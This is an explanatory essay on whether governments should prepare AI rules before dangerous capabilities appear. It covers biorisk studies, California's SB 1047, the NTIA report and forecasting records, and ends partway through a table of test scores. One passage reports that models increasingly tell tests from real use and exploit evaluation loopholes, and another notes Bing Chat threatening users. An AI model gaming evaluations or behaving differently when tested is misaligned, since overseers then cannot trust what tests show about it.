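# Preparing AI regulation before it is needed, and the objection that AI "can't do that yet"

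## What does preparing AI rules in advance mean, and what is the objection to it?

Preparing AI regulation in advance means deciding how a government would respond if AI systems gained a dangerous ability, and assembling the regulatory toolkit for that response (legal powers, information channels, staff and plans) before they gain it. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. A government's *response capability* is what it can do about such abilities. The proposals often concern capabilities that AI systems lack or have only in part. Critics can therefore raise the "not yet" objection, which is that current AI systems cannot do the thing in question, so policy on it can wait.

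The debate over biological weapons contains a clear example of each side. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked a US Senate subcommittee to set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to study whether AI could supply the knowledge that a would-be attacker cannot find in textbooks or through Google. AI systems at the time could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from them, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems two to three years later would fill in all the missing pieces.

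The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, replied nine months later. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) listed Amodei's testimony among the warnings that had contributed to calls for heavy regulation, and presented the episode as an example of the dangers of regulating too early. ITIF argued that experts had since looked more closely and concluded that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) gave attackers no significant new help. It cited RAND, a US research organisation, and a study by the developer OpenAI in which the model GPT-4 gave at most a mild *uplift*, meaning an increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with other available help.

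RAND's study was a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attacker. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, gave 15 small teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Eight specialists scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. The plans made with a model's help were not significantly better or worse than the rest. With so few teams, only a large effect would have shown up. The RAND researchers thought that differences between team members probably mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either the RAND or the OpenAI result as conclusive.

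Even taken at face value, the RAND result does not contradict Amodei's testimony. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and Amodei had already conceded that the models of that year were unreliable helpers. His warning was about the models of 2025 and 2026.

### What a government can do ahead of time

The most demanding option is to impose duties now. Amodei wanted a law requiring every new model to pass safety tests during development and before release, and he accepted that such strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Companies would face any slowdown from the first day, whether or not the feared capability ever arrived.

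A government can write a rule today that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. The condition is often a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which a specified safeguard or rule starts to apply. The usual way to find out whether a model has reached the threshold is a *capability evaluation*, which tests whether an AI system can perform a given task. Developers mostly run these evaluations before release. Companies already make conditional promises of this kind, called if-then commitments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks typically rest on if-then commitments.

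Governments can also build capacity without adding any duties, mainly at taxpayers' expense. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and he also asked for public money for measurement research under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a strategy of spending freely on such capacity while avoiding heavy rules for now.

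Real proposals, including Amodei's, combine these options, and the "not yet" objection is stronger against some than others. It is strong against immediate duties. In 2023, some experts wanted to ban open-source language models outright. ITIF could fairly call that an overreaction, because a ban would have burdened users immediately to prevent help that the models of the time barely gave. The objection is much weaker against a conditional rule, because the safeguard does not apply until a model reaches the threshold, and most of the burden comes only then. A critic of capacity-building must also argue either that the government will never need the capacity or that it could build it quickly later.

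### Four claims inside "not yet"

People who raise the objection may be making any of four claims, and they often slide from one to another. For some capability X:

1. AI systems cannot do X today.
2. AI systems will not be able to do X soon.
3. AI systems will never be able to do X.
4. Nobody has observed any harm from X.

The claim that AI "cannot today" do something applies only to the date on which it is made. Capability evaluations can support it. It is usually about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and which models those are changes every few months. It is easy to leave out the date, as ITIF's article does. The sentence it quotes from RAND is about the "current generation" of language models, but ITIF's own summary is about language models in general. By the end of 2025, two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), were arguing in *Contemporary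 Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They may be wrong, but a test of the models of 2023 cannot show that.

Saying "not soon" is a forecast, and it needs evidence about the rate of progress and the distance left to cover. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured that distance, and they called it prudent to keep watching. Amodei estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He put growth in the number of chips at two to five times a year, and said that their speed doubles every one to two years and the efficiency of the algorithms doubles every year. Together, these figures imply that power grows about 6 to 20 times a year. That is a good reason to expect better models, but a much weaker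 guide to when a model will be able to coach a novice through a particular laboratory procedure, because nobody has a reliable way to predict specific abilities from growth in power.

The claim that AI will "never" be able to do something depends on what kind of barrier stands in the way. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a newsletter essay, comes close to making this claim. It argues that the obstacle is experimental skill and specialised equipment. It is unclear how an AI model alone could make up for the lack of them, and anyone who has them probably doesn't need the AI. The essay concludes that governments should control physical supplies and leave the software alone. If that is right, rules on models would be the wrong tool in any year. The main counter-argument is that the barrier may weaken. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Anita Cicero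 of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised that possibility at an event in August 2024. She pointed to automated laboratories and to laboratories that people run remotely through the cloud, which might let someone with less expertise proceed by trial and error.

"No observed harm" is a claim about events, and it can be true even when "cannot today" is false. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No attack had prompted this. Harm may be absent from the record because a model lacks the capability, because safeguards worked, or because nobody tried. The record soon becomes informative about frequent, small harms such as fraud, but it provides almost no evidence about a rare and very large harm until the event that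 the policy was supposed to prevent.

### The hidden premise

The argument that policy can wait because AI cannot do X today depends on the premise that a government can build its response after X appears and before X does damage. People who make the argument seldom state this premise. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, even if the claim about today's AI is true and well supported.

The premise compares stretches of time. A government first has to notice that X has appeared. It then needs its *lead time*, the time from deciding to build a response to having it working. Waiting is safe only if

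noticing delay + lead time < time from the appearance of X to serious harm.

In a hypothetical case, officials need three months to confirm that a model can do X and two years to pass a law and staff an office. If serious harm follows a year after X appears, the response arrives 15 months late, even though people were right to say beforehand that AI could not yet do X. If a sound forecast put X ten years away, a government with a lead time of two years could safely do nothing for most of that decade. Treating "cannot today" as if it meant "not soon" can therefore lead governments to act too late.

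ITIF supplies part of the missing premise. It prefers existing, technology-neutral biosecurity policies, which apply whatever help an attacker has had. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and what they order, and Axios reported in 2024 that federally funded US researchers would soon have to buy from companies that do so. If this screening would stop attackers whether or not they use AI, much of the response already exists and needs almost no lead time. This is a serious argument, but it requires evidence of how well screening works, which studies of chatbots cannot provide.

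Others think the premise is usually false. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful but flexible powers takes years, so a government that waits until the risk is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They mostly assert this and offer little measurement. One case suggests that a capability may not stay with one cautious developer for long. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, notes that only about four months separated OpenAI's preview of o1, then its leading "reasoning" model, from a comparable release by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

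The speed of copying matters most with *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If one turns out to have a dangerous capability, a later law can govern its successors, but nobody can recall the copies already on people's computers.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends that anyone whose policy rests on an assumption flag it as an assumption and work out what would follow if it were false. Its example is a government that counts on steady growth in AI performance and should ask what it would lose if performance flattened. The same test applies to a government that counts on having time to regulate later.

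### Why the timing is hard

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the idea to legal scholarship of the 2000s and early 2010s and attributes the lag to the way legal institutions work. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. People also tend to underestimate steady exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25 per cent a year.

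Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but it would not resolve the *Collingridge dilemma*. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it. By the time they can see what needs to change, he wrote, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

Regulating late is hard because technologies become entrenched as firms invest, others build infrastructure around the product, and users form habits. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers are commonly said to have made the layout inefficient on purpose to slow down mechanical typewriters, yet computers still use it. Entrenchment also gives the status quo an unfair advantage over proposals for change, according to *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*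 (2019). The other side of the dilemma is that rules written early can quickly become obsolete. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but according to Winter and Bullock, the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) presents him as an advocate of proactive governance that adapts to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to address the dilemma. Lawmakers can keep regulation flexible enough to change as they learn more, or researchers can study early which futures are likely and which rules people in them would accept.

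Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem for AI, which they call the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers have to decide before there is strong scientific evidence about benefits and risks. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues add to Collingridge's account by explaining why the evidence comes late. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Developers also know things that governments do not, including which safety problems arose during development and what their unreleased systems can do.

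A second exchange over biology illustrates this dilemma. In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), published in the journal *Science*, Cicero and colleagues called for mandatory rules to stop advanced biological models (AI systems trained on data such as genetic sequences) from contributing to a pandemic. They granted that the models of the time gave only a blurry picture of new bacterial genomes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, answered that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before regulating such models. Measuring that capability requires laboratories, staff and access to the models, so someone who accepts her position has a reason to hold back on duties but start building capacity straight away.

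Even the claim that AI systems cannot do something today depends on how well their abilities are measured. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release, which makes a failed test weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

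## How has "it can't do that yet" been used in debates over AI law?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes that future AI systems might cause. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* gives as examples mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does more than $500 million of damage. The bill covered only very large models, mainly those that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause a catastrophe and, if so, take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. No AI system had caused such a catastrophe, and several of the bill's opponents based their case on that.

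### "Hypothetical" risks in California

On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to complain that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or created harmful weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. A week later, she and seven other Californian members of Congress urged the governor to veto the bill, which they said offered "very little public safety benefit" (Government Technology).

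Eight industry groups and think tanks went further that month in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had misused such a model to cause mass casualties. They added that, according to recent research, language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. This moves from a claim about observed harm to a claim about what AI can never do, and the research doesn't support the groups' conclusion. A model that cannot pick up skills by itself can still have dangerous skills from its training, and its developer can train a successor with more of them. People can also misuse a model that learns nothing on its own.

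The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) began with different objections. The Chamber and its allies agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were critical, but criticized the bill for "untenable liability risks" and intrusive duties to check customers.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered Lofgren with evidence of a trend. He cited press reports that models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability with biological weapons. One expert who had tested a model intensively said that "these tools had gone from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". This evidence challenges the inference that the law is unnecessary because AI has done no harm so far. It doesn't contradict what Lofgren said about harm, since a capability that models don't yet have has not hurt anyone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024),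 in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, also defended the bill by looking ahead, saying they were worried about the next generation of AI.

Lofgren's better argument was about what testers could not do yet. No standardised evaluation let a developer confirm with confidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, yet the bill based legal liability on guidance about such evaluations. This objection holds even if the models are dangerous. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just issued detailed draft guidance, and that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything. He was right about the danger of endless waiting, but a draft on good practice doesn't tell a developer which test result proves that a model is dangerous, so at least part of Lofgren's objection still holds.

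### What the veto message says

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he did not call the risks hypothetical. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He wanted "proactive guardrails" with enforceable penalties, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

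Newsom's main complaint was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and would apply stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. These are arguments about the bill's design, but the one about small models is itself a prediction, and Newsom gave no example of a small model that had caused a catastrophe.

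Newsom came closer to the "not yet" objection in one passage, where he refused to settle for a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A trajectory is a path over time, so a literal reading is that he wanted a forecast based on data. He did not say who should do the analysis or what result would justify a law. He also spoke approvingly of federal work against "demonstrable risks" and of the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks", language that sounds more like Lofgren's.

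Both sides could therefore find support in the veto message. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said he hoped the state would still protect the public "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs".

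### The NTIA report on open-weight models

Two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had also advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden had ordered, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions were warranted or to rule them out for the future. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

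Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that it is "difficult to extrapolate" open-weight models' capabilities from current evidence. Because the agency could not predict the risk, it recommended a programme to assess it, and did not claim that dangerous capabilities were far off.

Under the programme, the government would first collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits and disclosures. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds set beforehand, for which it would need to hire technical, legal and social-science specialists. Finally, if a model crossed a threshold and the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures. NTIA also wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed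 ones, which would help it plan. If the lag were a year, a government that found a dangerous capability in a closed model would have roughly a year to respond before anyone could download a model with the same capability.

An appendix shows how such a plan could work for weapons. Officials would assess how much training a person needs to make a given weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy, then look up the response in a grid. If making the weapon takes a specialised doctoral degree and the suppliers are heavily regulated, the listed response is to do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could make it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the materials or certain classes of model. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

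NTIA also warned that, if the government waited, the evidence to justify a restriction might arise only after developers had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. It did not examine in detail what legal authority a restriction would need, so a government that followed its advice would still have had to work that out.

In one endnote, NTIA said it could not yet discuss in any depth the risk of losing control of AI agents (systems that act in the world with some independence), because agents could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks. One of its sources described research on getting agents to do defined tasks such as booking flights. Within a year, OpenAI's agent Operator could make reservations and order groceries with little human help. This is a long way from escaping human control, but it shows how quickly a reason for setting a subject aside can go out of date.

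Lofgren cited the NTIA report against SB 1047 and described it accurately, including its advice to monitor. The report supports her worry that developers might stop releasing open-weight models if they were liable for what other people did with them. It is much weaker support for opposing the bill's testing requirements, since NTIA was willing to consider compulsory audits.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

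Around the time of the veto, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", the risks in question "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. They also called for a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society", such as a demonstrated harm or a particular capability, to candidate policy responses. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, noted that the blueprint was very close to an if-then commitment.

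Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Past experience is also a poor guide to disasters without precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

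Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, notably of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess who said each one. One is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain "to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from the Californian members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

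The likeness is striking but proves little, because a careful scientist could use the same sentence as a tobacco lobbyist when the evidence really is thin. To show that someone is stalling, a critic has to find out what that person knew at the time, or what they did about the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues make a stronger case for their proposal, which distinguishes two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, whereas *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information.

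They list 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register their frontier models. Eight more goals require developers to document:

- what a model is for, and basic facts such as its scale
- their own assessment of its risks
- an independent assessment
- their plans to reduce the risks
- how people use the model after release
- security measures
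- computing resources
- procedures for shutting the model down

The remaining goals are to give regulators full access to these documents and the public access to redacted versions, to let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, to label AI-generated content, to protect whistleblowers and to make developers report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues found that, as of February 2025, the US and the UK had each achieved only one of the 15 goals, which was to create a governance institute.

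They expect critics to say that this is too much work for developers, and answer that the biggest companies have already promised to do the most burdensome parts. That is a fair reply to the concern about paperwork, but it is less convincing on the comparison in court, which would turn documents into a standard for judging a company that is sued. Liability was one of the California Chamber of Commerce's main complaints about SB 1047, and calling a rule "process" would not resolve it.

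Newsom, meanwhile, had asked three senior academics for advice on guardrails. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular law, but it argues that a state may act before anyone has observed harm, because evidence-based policymaking "is not limited to data and observations of realized harms". The report also counts historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, as evidence. It notes that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

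The nuclear example supports the argument a little too easily, because physicists understand very well how a bomb works, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe methods for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc". A prediction about AI can count as evidence but still be weak. Bommasani and colleagues allow for this by recommending measures that generate more evidence, such as publishing information about models, third-party evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. Most of these are also on Casper and colleagues' list.

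Bommasani and colleagues also use tobacco and oil as case studies, but more cautiously. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and the energy industry had internal documents about climate risk, but they say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Unlike tobacco companies, AI developers have published warnings about their own products. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic announced precautionary safeguards for a new model. However, outsiders have little way of knowing what the developers chose to leave out.

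### Sincere and tactical uses

Nobody can observe motives directly, but some behaviour suggests that a person is sincere. Transformer proposes that people who are serious about evidence-based regulation should be able to pass a test, which is to name the findings that would make them support a rule. It also helps to ask whether they want the missing evidence collected and hold their own claims to the same standard.

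NTIA's record suggests that its objection was sincere. It asked for thresholds, wanted money and staff to measure models against them, and admitted how little it knew about future models. Newsom named no trigger for regulation in his veto message, but he commissioned the California Report on the subject and signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Lofgren's record also suggests a sincere objection. She said that standardised evaluations were missing, and she supported the parts of SB 1047 that would protect whistleblowers and provide public computing power for research. She also gave some evidence for her economic fears, noting that Meta had withheld an AI model from Europe because of the rules there.

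In their joint letter, NetChoice and its co-signatories dismissed the harms of AI as theoretical but described the damage to California's economy as "all too real", although SB 1047 was not yet law and the damage was also a prediction. Wiener told Lofgren that people had made similar predictions about California's data privacy law and had been wrong. The letter names no finding that would have changed the signatories' minds. Their basic position was that the law should punish people who misuse AI and leave its development alone. That position can be sincere, but it would be a reason to oppose SB 1047 even if models were already dangerous, so the claim that AI "can't do that yet" adds persuasive force without being the real ground of the objection.

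Another warning sign is that people can demand evidence for whichever risk they would rather not regulate. Lofgren treated discrimination by AI as an established harm that lawmakers should tackle first. But Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre on technology and geopolitics, who dismissed rules on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" for lack of "massive evidence".

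Financial interests are a weaker clue. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had company ties that they did not disclose in the article. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data firms. Readers should have been told about these ties. But two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, then worked on the California Report, which accepts acting before harm occurs and recommends new disclosure requirements for the industry. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted evidence only as an excuse for delay. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one group.

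Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic data in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of the comments that organisations and individuals send to US federal agencies about possible AI rules. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, near-duplicates and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against 101 hand-annotated documents, and controlled for comment length when comparing types of commenter.

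Businesses cited less evidence than any group except private individuals. Universities, civil society organisations and government bodies each included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which an industry gains control of regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else, and found little sign of it in the comments alone. They concluded that businesses' sparse citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they described as "a potential delay tactic".

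The data do not establish the charge of delay, because Tran and colleagues did not record what each comment argued for, or whether the businesses with few citations were the ones calling for evidence. A cited website can be a company's technical report or a news story, and the study does not reliably separate the two. Trade associations, which speak for many of the same businesses, cited many laws and government documents. To test the charge, a researcher would need to identify the firms that ask regulators for more evidence and examine what those firms submit.

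## How have claims about what AI cannot do aged?

In the dispute over SB 1047, Lofgren and Wiener argued about models that did not yet exist, so neither could prove the other wrong. Older claims about the limits of AI are easier to judge because it is now clear whether many of them were right.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing listed some of the oldest claims about what machines cannot do. People said that a machine would never have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. Software now routinely learns from examples and writes fluent prose, but there is still no test for whether a machine enjoys strawberries. Turing's own forecast was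 too early. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of passing for human in a five-minute typed conversation, but the chatbots of 2000 fell well short of that.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that AI researchers were exaggerating their progress, pointed out that chess programs could not play even at an amateur level. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied, correctly, that he had only described the programs of 1965, but many readers had taken him to mean that computers would never play better. His opponents had been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

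Anyone can add examples for either side, so this list cannot show which side is wrong more often. Forecasts written down before the outcome are much better evidence.

### Forecasts that people recorded in advance

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of prediction, and the rest were experts in the relevant subjects. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them asked how well AI systems would do on tests:

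- MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level
- QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts
- the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students

The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to outcomes that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

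| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one, forecasters who are neither too cautious nor too bold should average about 50 per cent over many questions. Both groups were well below that, and the superforecasters were much further off. However, there were only four questions, and a single advance in language models can raise all four scores, so the result is weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

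The participants were not pessimistic about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Someone who says "not yet" about every new technology is following much the same rule and will often be right, but the rule would have failed badly on these AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run catastrophe, so the results don't show that the people who fear AI most are right.

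Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had begun a similar experiment in August 2021 by commissioning forecasts of the best MATH score in June of each of the next four years. The forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent for 2022, but the best score was 50.3 per cent, mostly because of one model, Google's Minerva.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that some forecasters did better in the second round. A year after he published his own forecasts in July 2022, the MATH score was slightly below his middle estimate and the MMLU score somewhat above it. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The forecasters he had originally commissioned on the platform Hypermind were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would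 already give 74.2 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, also concludes that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

In the first year, Steinhardt thought that experts were even worse than the commissioned forecasters. He later noticed that he had been judging the experts by informal hallway conversations, whereas in the second year they gave numerical forecasts with a little money at stake. He added that experts who volunteer to record a forecast may be better than average. This matters for legislation because lawmakers mostly receive testimony and open letters, which are more like hallway conversations than numerical forecasts.

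Not everyone underestimates AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 2025 results with the forecasts of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. Their forecasts were too low for a test of computer use (60 per cent against an actual 72.6) and too high for a test of fixing software (88 against 80.9). The largest error among the five tests was in cybersecurity, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The survey recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, so its respondents do not represent experts in general. Still, people who followed the field closely could predict most scores fairly well a year ahead, which suggests that the earlier errors were avoidable.

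### One list of supposed limits, followed to 2026

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who studies the security of machine-learning systems, checked his own past claims. From about 2018 to 2021 he gave talks that treated language models as toys. Around 2021 he was confident that a system trained to predict the next word could not write coherently for more than a few paragraphs. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, admitted, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He invited anyone who still saw a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and suggested four candidates:

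- Language models cannot generalise from a few examples, so they could never learn a new board game by reading the rules.
- They cannot produce anything clearly better than the best of their training data.
- They cannot reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead.
- They cannot create new knowledge.

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tests whether a system can generalise from a few examples. Scores rose only from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many people therefore expected real progress to take years. But in March 2025 Carlini pointed out that OpenAI's o3 was solving such puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, requires the player to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on it in July 2026, nearly four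 times the previous record, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026).

The claim about training data was already partly wrong when Carlini listed it. Researchers had trained language models on chess games between weak players, and the models learned to play better than anyone in those games. The claim about a fixed number of steps was also doubtful, because a model can write out intermediate steps and build on them. Four months after the essay, AI systems reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad, where a solution can take many steps. In 2026 Anthropic reported a perfect score for Claude Opus 5 on that year's problems, although the company used its own grading procedure.

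Carlini thought new knowledge might be the barrier for AI that lasts, but he found it hard to define. People usually make something "new" by applying old ideas to a different problem. A sceptic can describe almost any machine proof or discovery the same way, so the claim that AI cannot produce new knowledge may never be disproved, whatever AI systems do.

Carlini wrote the list to make a point, and he already knew of counterexamples to three of the four claims, so their failure reveals little about sceptics in general. His argument about the evidence for such limits is more useful. Physics explains why a hot-air balloon cannot reach the moon, but nobody knows of a comparable law for language models. That doesn't mean progress must continue, and Carlini thought a plateau was possible too. He compared AI with the US space programme, which put people on the moon within about a decade of its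 founding and then lost much of its funding. (Carlini disclosed that he was about to join Anthropic.)

### Test scores from 2020 to 2026

Most of the scores below come from Kaliaperumal, Epoch AI and Steinhardt. The final row uses figures from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

| Test | Early score | Later score | Changes and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.9% (May 2020) | 91.8% (December 2024) | Too easy to separate the best models by 2024 |
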